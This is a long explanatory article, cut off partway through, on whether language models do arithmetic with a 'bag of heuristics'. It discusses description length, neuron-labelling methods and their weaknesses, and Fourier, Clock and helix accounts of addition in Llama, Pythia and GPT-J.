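# Bags of heuristics in neural networks, and whether capable networks can be explained briefly

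## Background: rules, algorithms and the length of an explanation

In research on neural networks, a bag of heuristics is an unordered collection of simple rules whose small contributions add up to an answer. Each rule, or heuristic, responds to one pattern in the input and favours some answers over others. The phrase became widely known when Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that several language models do basic arithmetic this way. Later work, such as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), builds on their result.

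The finding bears on an assumption that researchers make in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by examining its internal computations. They assume that there is something intelligible to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems such as neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true, and they write that convincing arguments against it should lead researchers to reconsider their focus. A capable network with no explanation much shorter than the network itself would count against the principle, at least for readers with limited time and memory.

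### How a transformer produces an answer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer. It replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward part, which both add their output to the incoming vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), points out that this additive design makes transformers comparatively easy to separate into components. Apart from some rescaling, the final vector is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the components.

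Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Given the prompt "71 + 87 =", the model produces its answer at the equals sign, where the starting vector contains nothing about 71 or 87. A head at that position computes a query, compares it with a key at each earlier position, and copies a vector called the value from the positions where the key and query match well. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares the heads to routers.

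The feed-forward part, also known as a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of neurons. A neuron has an input pattern that activates it and an output vector that it writes, so the output of the whole part is a weighted sum:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here a₁ is how strongly the first neuron activates on the current input, and v₁ is its output vector, which is fixed after training. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a neuron that activates on the Golden Gate Bridge and whose output vector means "in San Francisco". They present this as an idealisation. Many neurons activate on several unrelated patterns, and many patterns are spread over several neurons, so equating one neuron with one rule is an assumption that needs its own evidence.

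After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities. A neuron in a late layer can therefore make certain answers more likely quite directly. For example, its output vector may raise the logits of all numbers between 150 and 180.

### Finding out which components matter

A neuron may activate on a pattern and still have no effect on the answer. Researchers test whether it has one by changing the computation while it runs. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it had on another input. For example, researchers might run the model on "71 + 87 =", insert one neuron's activation from "20 + 15 =", and measure how far the probability of 158 falls and that of 35 rises. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over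 many inputs.

The components that carry out a given task form a circuit. Researchers then ask how much of the network's behaviour the circuit reproduces, which is its faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the result with two reference points:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Each term is a score for the correct answer. If the full model scores 1.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit alone 0.9, the faithfulness is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient. Barez and colleagues recommend separately testing whether it is necessary, by ablating the circuit and measuring how much performance drops, and comparing both results with those for random sets of components of the same size. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other, for example when the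 rest of the network contains a backup.

Even a perfectly faithful circuit is only a list of parts. Someone still has to describe what the parts do, and that description may be short or very long.

### Three ways to add two numbers

Adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99 is a task with 10,000 possible questions, counting 71 + 87 and 87 + 71 separately. The answers range from 0 to 198.

A machine can memorise the task by storing a table of all 10,000 answers. It then answers every question in the task correctly, but the table has no entry for 100 + 5.

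A network can also use an algorithm, a compact procedure that follows the same steps to get the right answer for every input of a given kind. One example is the addition method children learn at school: add the last digits, write down the last digit of the result, carry the one if there is one, and move to the next column. It works for numbers of any length.

A bag of heuristics might answer 71 + 87 as follows. One neuron activates when the sum lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of all answers in that range. Another activates when the sum ends in 8 and raises the logits of 8, 18, 28 and so on. A third does the same for sums between 145 and 165. Only 158 is raised by all three, and every other answer is raised by two at most. None of these neurons requires the exact sum, because rough estimates of the two numbers are enough for the ranges and their last digits are enough for the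 ending. But if one boundary is slightly off, or one neuron activates too weakly, 168 may come out ahead. Such a mechanism can therefore answer most questions correctly and still get some wrong.

The borders between these cases are less sharp than the example suggests, partly because an algorithm is more abstract than any program that carries it out. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, illustrates this with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One textbook version obtains each remainder by repeated subtraction, while another only specifies taking the remainder, by any method. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the other one, but the reverse is not true. Similarly, the instruction "add the last digits" doesn't specify whether the machine counts upwards, consults a small table or combines several heuristics. A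 network could therefore follow the school method in outline and still carry out each step with a bag of heuristics.

### Description length

The three ways of adding differ greatly in the length of their descriptions. Each entry in the full table is one of 199 numbers and takes log₂ 199, or about 7.64, bits, so the 10,000 entries take about 76,000 bits. Using just one regularity, that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter, reduces the table to 5,050 entries, or about 39,000 bits. A program for the school method takes a few hundred bits.

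The length of a bag of heuristics depends on how many rules it has and how irregular they are. Suppose it has 1,000 rules about ranges, which together answer 95% of the questions correctly. If each rule needs two end points of 7.64 bits and a strength of 8 bits, the rules take about 23,000 bits. Reproducing the full table also requires a correction for each of the 500 failures. Each correction specifies the question (13.3 bits) and the right answer (7.6 bits), so together they add about 10,500 bits. The total of roughly 34,000 bits is less than half the length of the full table and on the order of a hundred times the length of the program.

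This total is a description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in an agreed language, including corrections for errors. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, writes it as L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis H and L(D|H) is the length of the data D once the reader has H. The second term stops anyone from making an explanation look short by leaving out the cases it gets wrong.

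The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Grünwald compares two sequences of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The other records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it almost certainly has to quote the sequence in full. No method can find the shortest program for every object, so in practice researchers measure length in more restricted languages. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the minimum description length principle as a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity.

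Both measures depend on the language. In most programming languages addition is built in and "a+b" is almost the whole program, but in a language without it the program must include the steps for carrying. For general-purpose languages this effect is limited, because the lengths of the shortest programs for an object in two such languages differ by no more than a constant, however long the object is. As Grünwald notes, this bound is of little use for small objects, for which the constant may exceed everything else. In the addition example, a difference between 300 and 600 bits may only reflect the choice of language, but a difference between 600 and 76,000 is much harder to explain that way. The language also has to be settled before the measuring starts, because otherwise one could cheat by choosing a language in which a single symbol stands for the network being described.

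A short description is not necessarily an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the steps inside the network. If a network adds correctly using a bag of heuristics, the school method of addition predicts all its answers but misdescribes how the network computes them. A short program for a task therefore does not show that the network's own mechanism has a short explanation.

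### Three separate claims

Someone who reads that a model relies on a bag of heuristics may conclude that its mechanism consists of many rules, that no short explanation of the mechanism exists, or that nobody can verify whether the network is safe. These three claims are independent enough that each needs its own evidence.

Many rules can follow from one short recipe. For example, a hypothetical network could add two whole numbers from 0 to 99 with 208 neurons, one for each run of ten consecutive whole numbers, from the run that starts at −9 to the run that starts at 198. Each neuron activates when the sum falls within its run, and adds one point to the logit of every possible answer in that run. For 71 + 87, ten neurons activate, and the answer 158 gets ten points because it lies in all ten runs. Its neighbours 157 and 159 get nine, and more distant answers get fewer. The network answers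 all 10,000 questions correctly. A researcher who sorted its neurons one at a time would accurately report 208 overlapping heuristics and no single neuron that holds the sum. Listed individually, at 23 bits each, the rules take about 4,800 bits. The recipe that generates them takes a line or two of code, or a few hundred bits, and it describes the actual mechanism. The number of rules is therefore a poor guide to the length of the explanation until someone has looked for a pattern among them.

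A system with no short explanation may still be possible to verify as safe. For example, a machine might look up its answers in a table of 10,000 numbers, each picked at random from 0 to 999. The table almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. But if safety means never giving an answer above 198, and the machine's last step replaces any larger number with 198, that step alone guarantees safety, whatever the table contains. Real networks seldom have a feature that makes verification this easy, and the properties people care about are harder to define. Still, a proof about one property need not explain everything else the network does.

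### What "explanatorily irreducible" means

A network is explanatorily irreducible, for a stated behaviour and a stated tolerance of error, if it has no explanation much shorter than the network itself. For a narrow behaviour, it makes sense to compare the explanation with the circuit that carries out the behaviour. A model with eight billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits, and even the complete addition table would be short compared with that. An explanation much shorter than the network can also be too long to read. A million pages of 3,000 characters come to 24 billion bits, less than a fifth of the length of such a model.

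Whether a network has a short explanation depends on which behaviour is being explained and how much error is allowed. Reproducing a table of 10,000 random answers between 0 and 198 exactly requires about 76,000 bits. Reproducing each answer to within 10 requires only about 33,000, because ten intervals of 21 numbers cover the whole range. Reproducing only whether each answer is odd or even requires 10,000 bits.

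In *Dmitry's Koan*, the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob (2025) states this dependence as a maxim: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." At the highest precision, an explanation would have to account for every accident of the training data, which no researcher wants. At the lowest, almost any explanation is good enough. Vaintrob notes that, by the usual training measure, a model that predicts each word from the few words before it recovers most of what a large language model achieves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that researchers must also choose how to measure precision, and that the right choice depends on the purpose. A rough explanation may be enough for steering or monitoring a model, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system may need a far more exact explanation, which will generally be longer.

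## Finding the neurons that do arithmetic and sorting them into rules

The length of an explanation depends on what its author counts as the network's parts. Much of the later work on arithmetic starts from the parts that Nikankin and colleagues identified in October 2024. They studied four language models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without giving them extra training in arithmetic. All four are small and dated by the standards of late 2026, but anyone can download them and repeat the experiments. Most of the published detail concerns Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers.

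### Locating the circuit

Each prompt has four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign. Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step, at the equals sign. Nikankin and colleagues used 100 prompts per operator to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it. They included only prompts that the model answers correctly.

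They located the important components by activation patching. For example, they ran the model on "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, and replaced the output of one attention head or one MLP with its output on "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They then measured how far the probabilities of both answers moved:

effect = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

P is a probability before the replacement and P* is the probability after it. Suppose the replacement lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003. The first fraction is 2 and the second is 0.5, so the effect is 1.25. Most of the effect comes from 38, which remains very unlikely, because the formula measures relative changes. The choice of formula seems to matter little, since the same components ranked highest when the researchers used logits instead.

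The patching showed that a few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the operator to the equals sign, and the MLPs in the middle and late layers turn it into an answer. In Llama3-8B, one head in layer 16 copies from the first number and one in layer 15 copies from the second. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needs 20.

Nikankin and colleagues measured an average faithfulness of 0.96 for this circuit, with a low of 0.90 for multiplication. They calculated faithfulness from a score that divides the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, so 0.96 is not the share of prompts that the circuit alone answers correctly. For example, if the correct answer is 158 and has a logit of 19, but 168 has the highest logit at 20, the score is 0.95 even though the model gives the wrong answer.

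To find out where the answer first appears, the researchers trained probes, which are linear classifiers that predict the answer from the vector at a given layer and position. The probes succeeded only at the equals sign, from layer 16 onwards. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar delay in GPT-NeoX-20B by converting the vector into token probabilities after every layer. For additions with larger numbers, the right answer emerged around layers 35 to 40 of 44. *All for One* (2025) also places the computation late and at the last token, in a variety of models. However, a linear probe can miss an answer that an earlier layer stores nonlinearly, and converting a vector into token probabilities reveals only what is already in the format of the output.

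### From layers to single neurons

Each MLP in Llama3-8B has about 14,000 neurons. Nikankin and colleagues patched them one at a time and ranked them by effect. They then set all but the highest-ranked neurons in the middle and late layers to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%), or about 3,200 across 16 layers, was enough for high faithfulness. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division each rely on a somewhat different set of neurons, so they analysed four separate circuits.

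Single neurons are a more defensible unit of analysis than researchers long assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of features that a separately trained network extracts from the model. On a grammar task in Llama 3.1 8B, the neuron circuits were about as small and as faithful as the feature circuits.

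### Matching neurons to rules

For each important neuron, Nikankin and colleagues recorded the activations on every pair of numbers from 0 to 300 and plotted them as a heatmap. Many heatmaps show stripes or blocks that are easy to identify. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Another neuron activates on multiplications with a multiple of 13. A third activates when a number is subtracted from itself, and this neuron raises the logit of 0.

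The researchers drew up a list of rules from such patterns. Range rules cover intervals of fixed lengths, such as 30 or 100 numbers. Remainder rules cover division by 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15, and digit patterns cover cases such as "ends in 5" or "has a 6 in the tens place". These rules can apply to either of the two numbers or to the result. The list also includes a rule for identical numbers and, for division problems, rules for small sets of unrelated results.

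An automatic procedure then compared every neuron with every rule. For the rule "the result of the subtraction lies between 150 and 180", it works as follows:

1. List the prompts that the rule covers. With numbers from 0 to 300 and no negative results, there are 45,451 subtractions, and the rule covers 4,216 of them.
2. Rank all the prompts by how strongly the neuron activates. For a rule about results, first multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the right answer, so that the ranking reflects how much the neuron helps.
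3. Take the top 4,216 prompts in the ranking and count how many of them are on the rule's list.
4. If the overlap is at least 60%, which here means 2,530 prompts, give the neuron the label.

A neuron can receive several labels. Some labelled neurons directly raise the logits of the answers that fit their rule. Others respond to only one of the two numbers, for example by activating when the first number is even, and often pass information to later layers instead. The procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. Nikankin and colleagues inspected unlabelled neurons and found no pattern they could clearly name.

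### How a few rules can single out 158

Four rules are enough to show how a model could answer "226 − 68 =". One is the rule of neuron 12439, which fits answers from 150 to 180, and the other three are invented for this illustration. Each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it.

| Possible answer | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | Even | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
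| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 163 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only the numbers from 150 to 160 are in both ranges. An even number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 must end in 8, and 158 is the only such number between 150 and 160. As in the earlier addition example, the last digits and a rough estimate are usually enough to apply the rules.

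Without the rule for the range from 130 to 160, the answers 158, 168 and 178 would tie at three points. Without the rule for even numbers, 158 would tie with 153. A real model has many more rules, and they overlap, so after losing one kind of rule it should often still favor the right answer, but by a smaller margin.

### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested this by ablating all the neurons with a given label, setting their activations to zero. For each rule, they compared 100 prompts that fit it with 100 that don't, all of which the model had answered correctly. Accuracy on the prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from an average of 95%. It fell less, on average, on the other prompts. They suggest that accuracy fell no further because some neurons don't activate on every prompt their rule covers, and because other rules also support each prompt.

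They also repeated the test on individual prompts. For each prompt, they identified the rules it fits and ablated the neurons that best match those rules. For comparison, they ablated the same number of neurons whose rules the prompt doesn't fit. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when they ablated the matching neurons, so the labels predict which neurons matter for which prompt.

However, this comparison is a weaker test than it looks. A neuron whose rule doesn't fit the prompt will usually have a low activation on it, and setting a low activation to zero changes little. Under almost any account of the model, ablating active neurons would do more damage than ablating inactive ones. A stricter control would ablate neurons that are equally active on the prompt but whose rules don't fit it.

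### Wrong answers and training

Llama3-8B answers 97% of the additions correctly, 96% of the subtractions, 92% of the divisions and 84% of the multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues regard such errors as a sign that the model has no general algorithm, and they tested two explanations for them on 50 prompts the model answered correctly and 50 it answered incorrectly. The first was that the failed prompts fit too few rules, but on average they fit more rules than the successful ones. The second was that the rules' neurons give the right answer too little support, and their total contribution to its logit was indeed slightly higher when the model succeeded. But the difference is small, and it doesn't account for how much support the wrong answers received. A network that carries out an algorithm with some noise would also make occasional errors of this kind.

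Nikankin and colleagues studied how the heuristics developed in Pythia-6.9B because its developers had published versions from throughout training. They examined the final version, after 143,000 steps, and earlier ones every 10,000 steps back to step 23,000, the first at which the model did reasonably well at arithmetic. The neurons in the final bag of heuristics acquired their labels gradually. At the intermediate stages, neurons that already had their final label accounted for an average of 79% of the labelled neurons' contribution to performance. Ablating 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit the prompt reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage.

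On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that another mechanism based on an algorithm is "unlikely". The ablations make an independent backup mechanism unlikely, since a backup would have kept some answers right. They are weaker evidence that the labelled neurons form an unordered collection, because ablating neurons that carried out the steps of an algorithm would also ruin the answers.

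### The same neurons in word problems and code

All these prompts were bare expressions such as "226 − 68 =". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, from July 2026, extends the work to word problems and Python code in three Llama models. Accuracy varies widely with the format. Out of 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B gets 97% right as code, 75% as bare expressions and 65% as word problems. The researchers wanted to know whether the model uses different neurons for each format or the same neurons less successfully in some formats.

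The researchers ranked the neurons in each format separately. Patching every neuron takes a lot of compute, so they first estimated the effects from gradients, which indicate how the output responds to small changes in an activation, and then patched only the 2,000 most promising neurons in each layer. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less as the lists got longer.

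To test whether the shared neurons are sufficient, the researchers set all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards to their averages. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to the full model's. Multiplication and division required more. To test whether the shared neurons are necessary, the researchers ablated only those neurons. Faithfulness fell quickly, whereas ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. Both results apply only to the late MLPs, because neither test ablated the attention heads or the earlier layers.

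In one experiment, the researchers repaired wrong answers to problems that the model solves in one format, such as code, but not as a bare expression. They ran the bare expression and replaced the activations of the shared neurons with those from the successful run. Replacing only about 50 neurons' activations per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Replacing the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a separate one.

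Both runs have the same right answer, so the replaced activations may just carry that answer over, which would be a simpler explanation. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) shows how this could happen. Yan ran Llama-3-8B on one addition and replaced the entire vector at the last token with the vector from another addition. When the replacement was made at layer 17 or later, the model gave the other problem's answer every time. By that depth, the last position contains either the answer or everything the model needs to compute it.

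Inserting activations from a problem with different numbers would help to separate the two readings. If the model then gives the other problem's answer, the neurons are carrying an answer from one run to the other, and the repair is weak evidence about why the original run failed. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* includes this control in its design, but its discussion of the results compares the repairs only with random neurons.

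The researchers also sorted the shared neurons into rules. On average, 31% of the labelled neurons received exactly the same kinds of label in all three formats, ranging from 20% for multiplication to 54% for addition. Shuffled labels would have produced 5% or less, so the agreement is above chance, but it is much weaker than the overlap in the neurons themselves. It also does not test the labels independently, because the study uses the same list of rules and 60% threshold as Nikankin and colleagues, and the same restriction to correctly answered prompts, single-token numbers and late layers. Any bias in those choices would appear in all three formats.

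### Choices that could produce the result

The restriction to correctly answered prompts matters little for addition in Llama3-8B, where it excludes 3% of cases, but it matters far more in the weaker models. Pythia-6.9B solves 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions, so its subtraction circuit describes a small and probably atypical minority of cases. If the restriction biases the results, a search that includes failed prompts should find important neurons that the original search missed. The repair experiment uses failed prompts, but it relies on neurons that the researchers had selected using correctly answered ones.

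The type of ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's importance. Nikankin and colleagues replaced activations with averages to measure faithfulness but with zeros to remove rules. Arora and colleagues note that setting activations to zero may put a network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Accuracy could then fall because of this disturbance, even if the neuron's information was unimportant. If so, accuracy should fall less when researchers repeat the test with averages or with activations from other prompts.

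Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge multi-digit tokens as a limitation. The methods people learn at school depend on separate digits, and a model that reads 226 as one token doesn't receive them separately. A model that writes one digit at a time also has an easier task at each step. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) examined such a model, Gemma 2 9B, as it wrote the first digit of a three-digit sum. They found many neurons that respond to the hundreds digits, some that respond to the tens and none that respond to the units. Single-digit tokens don't necessarily lead to an algorithm, though. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that models add several numbers by a heuristic that looks only one digit ahead, however they split numbers into tokens.

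The fixed list of rules is a more serious concern, because a procedure that can only find ranges, remainders and digit patterns will describe any network in those terms. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories reflect what people can recognise. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues used other categories for Llama3-8B and got a more orderly description. They looked for neurons whose activations depend on the digits in one column, then replaced the activations of one column's neurons with those from another problem. For example, the model normally answers 347 + 231 with 578. When the units neurons are given their activations from 261 + 512, which is 773, the answer becomes 573. These replacements changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

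Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of the heuristics are fragments of these digit circuits. A neuron for "remainder 4 when divided by 5" would belong to the units circuit, and a neuron for "between 200 and 290" to the hundreds circuit. So far they have supported this only by inspecting selected neurons, and their main experiments avoid additions that require carrying. Their circuits include about 60% of the neurons in a layer on average, compared with 1.5% for Nikankin and colleagues. They selected neurons whose activations vary with a digit, whereas Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons whose replacement changes the answer. The number of neurons in the bag therefore depends heavily on how they are selected.

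Some candidate rules are also easy for a neuron to match by chance. "The result lies between 150 and 180" covers 9% of the subtractions, so a neuron that activated at random would reach an overlap of about 9%, far below the threshold. But "the first number is even" covers half of all additions, so a random neuron would reach 50%. A random neuron would easily pass the test for "the first number lies between 0 and 100", which covers 79% of the multiplications whose answer is below 1,000, because a large first number can be paired with only a few second numbers.

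The published procedure doesn't correct for this effect. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, all 733 shared neurons for multiplication received a label, but only 594 of the 784 for addition did, which is consistent with the effect. The division results are not consistent with it. "The result lies between 0 and 100" covers more than 99% of the divisions, so every neuron should have passed, yet 344 of 768 received no label. The code may therefore contain a safeguard that the description omits. Researchers could settle this by shuffling each neuron's activations across the prompts, running the procedure again and reporting how many neurons still receive a label.

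Arora and colleagues ran a related check on 10,000 additions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They measured each neuron's contribution to the output and tested how well it separates sums with a given remainder from all other sums. For division by 10, where the remainder is the last digit, they found at least one neuron that does this well for each of the ten digits. When they repeated the search for division by 2 to 9, they found one such neuron for 2, one for 5 and practically none for the rest. This is good evidence that last-digit rules exist in addition, and a reason to doubt labels such as "remainder 4 when divided by 7". The automatic descriptions of these neurons also show that they respond to more than arithmetic. For example, the description of one neuron that responds to sums ending in 7 mentions years in texts about US presidents.

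The threshold of 60% is partly a matter of judgement. Nikankin and colleagues had no list of correct labels to compare with, so they estimated by hand how many false labels and omissions each threshold produced. For example, a neuron might activate only on sums ending in 7. The rule "remainder 2 when divided by 5" covers sums ending in 2 or 7, so half of the rule's prompts match the neuron perfectly, and random picks for the other half bring the overlap to about 56%. The neuron would therefore receive this misleading label at a threshold of 55% but not at 60%. The figure of 91% would be more convincing if the share of labelled neurons stayed nearly constant between thresholds of, say, 50% and 80%.

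The restriction to late layers may influence the conclusion most. It is reasonable, because Yan found that Llama-3-8B still gives the right answer at least 99.9% of the time when all attention from layer 18 onwards is switched off, so the remaining work takes place in the MLPs at the last token. But in the first MLP, Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to numbers near 170, to numbers above 100 and to numbers ending in 8. The late neurons therefore receive input that already encodes size and last digit, and they may respond to ranges and remainders mainly for that reason. If so, hundreds of them should read from the same few directions in the network's activations. Someone could then describe those directions once and derive the individual rules from them. Researchers attempt roughly this when they explain addition in such models by Fourier features or by a "Clock" algorithm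 that adds numbers as angles.

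## Testing whether the rules are parts of one algorithm

### Adding numbers as angles

The Clock algorithm comes from research on small transformers whose only task is modular addition. This is addition that keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock face. Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a network with a single layer does it, and Zhong and colleagues gave the method its name later that year. If the fixed number is 100, then 71 + 87 gives 58, and the algorithm works as follows:

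1. Place each number on a circle on which a full turn stands for 100. Each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 71 lies at 255.6 degrees and 87 at 313.2 degrees. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. Add the angles. The network can do this by multiplying the stored values, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a similar formula holds for the sine. The result is 568.8 degrees, which is the same direction as 208.8 degrees.
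3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the result. The answer 58 lies at exactly 208.8 degrees and scores 1.

On this circle, 57 and 59 score 0.998, so a little noise could give either of them the highest score. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* explains. On a circle that makes a full turn every 10 numbers, 57 and 59 score only 0.81, although 48 and 68 tie with 58. Each circle uses two Fourier features, directions in the network's activations that vary as the sine and cosine of a number, with a fixed period.

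Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use a different method, called Pizza. These networks average the two points on the circle instead of multiplying sines and cosines. The average lies at half the sum of the two angles, so a later step has to double its angle. When the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is the centre, which has no direction, so the network has to rely on its other circles. Both methods start from numbers on circles, so finding circles in a network does not show that it uses the Clock.

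There is strong evidence that small networks rely on a few Fourier features. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), researchers reduced the MLP activations of such networks to their average and five Fourier components. The networks still solved the task, and they needed those components. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a modular addition network whose 18 neurons form groups, one for each frequency. The neurons in a group peak at different points of the cycle. Like the 208 overlapping neurons in the earlier hypothetical network, these neurons could be mistaken for a bag of heuristics, although one short formula describes them all.

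### A helix in three language models

In February 2025, four months after the bag-of-heuristics result, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that general language models use a form of the Clock. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, and Llama3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama3-8B. On all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scores 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

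Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and searched the vectors after the first layer for patterns that repeat at regular intervals. They found strong ones with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the vectors also move along a nearly straight line as the number grows. The researchers combined the line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and called the resulting shape a generalised helix:

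vector for a ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The matrix C converts the nine values in brackets into the 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J's vectors, and the researchers fitted it separately for each layer. One of the nine is redundant, because the sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number. The researchers chose period 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

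The circles may protect against noise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line very closely to GPT-J's number vectors (R² = 0.997). Yet adding positions along that line would give the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% of them right.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they took a prompt such as "20 + 87 =", replaced the vector for 20 with the helix's approximation of the vector for 71, and measured how much the logit of 158 (71 + 87) rose. They compared the helix with the actual vector for 71 and with an approximation from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that keeps the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Both approximations used nine dimensions. The table gives the rise in the logit at the best layer for addition and five other tasks.

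| Task | Actual vector | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Whether a is odd or even | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix does well on the first three tasks and worse than PCA on the last three. The last task only requires the model to repeat the number, so the vectors evidently contain information about numbers that the helix omits. But two checks supported the result for addition. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked for the other 20%, and one fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no useful effect.

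According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own positions in the text.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert this helix into logits.

At some layers, the nine-dimensional helix for a + b at the last position preserves the model's behaviour better than a 27-dimensional PCA does. This is good evidence that the model represents the sum as a helix, but weaker evidence that it uses the Clock, because the researchers could not isolate how the MLPs carry out the third step. They suspect the MLPs multiply sines and cosines, but something like the Pizza method could produce the same helix.

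The fit for the sum is also weaker in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses modified or additional algorithms. Much of the detailed evidence for a bag of heuristics comes from Llama3-8B, so each account is based on the models that best support it.

### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

The most direct evidence for a compact mechanism in a Llama model appeared in May 2026. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle with a period of 12, which might suggest that it would find the answer by moving around the circle.

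Feucht and colleagues located this sum by searching for a set of at most 16 directions that carry a given quantity. They checked each set by replacing a vector's values along those directions with the values from another prompt. Before the MLP in layer 18, they could replace the starting month or the number of months separately, but afterwards they could replace only the answer. When they copied the answer's values from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the sum from the months question, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

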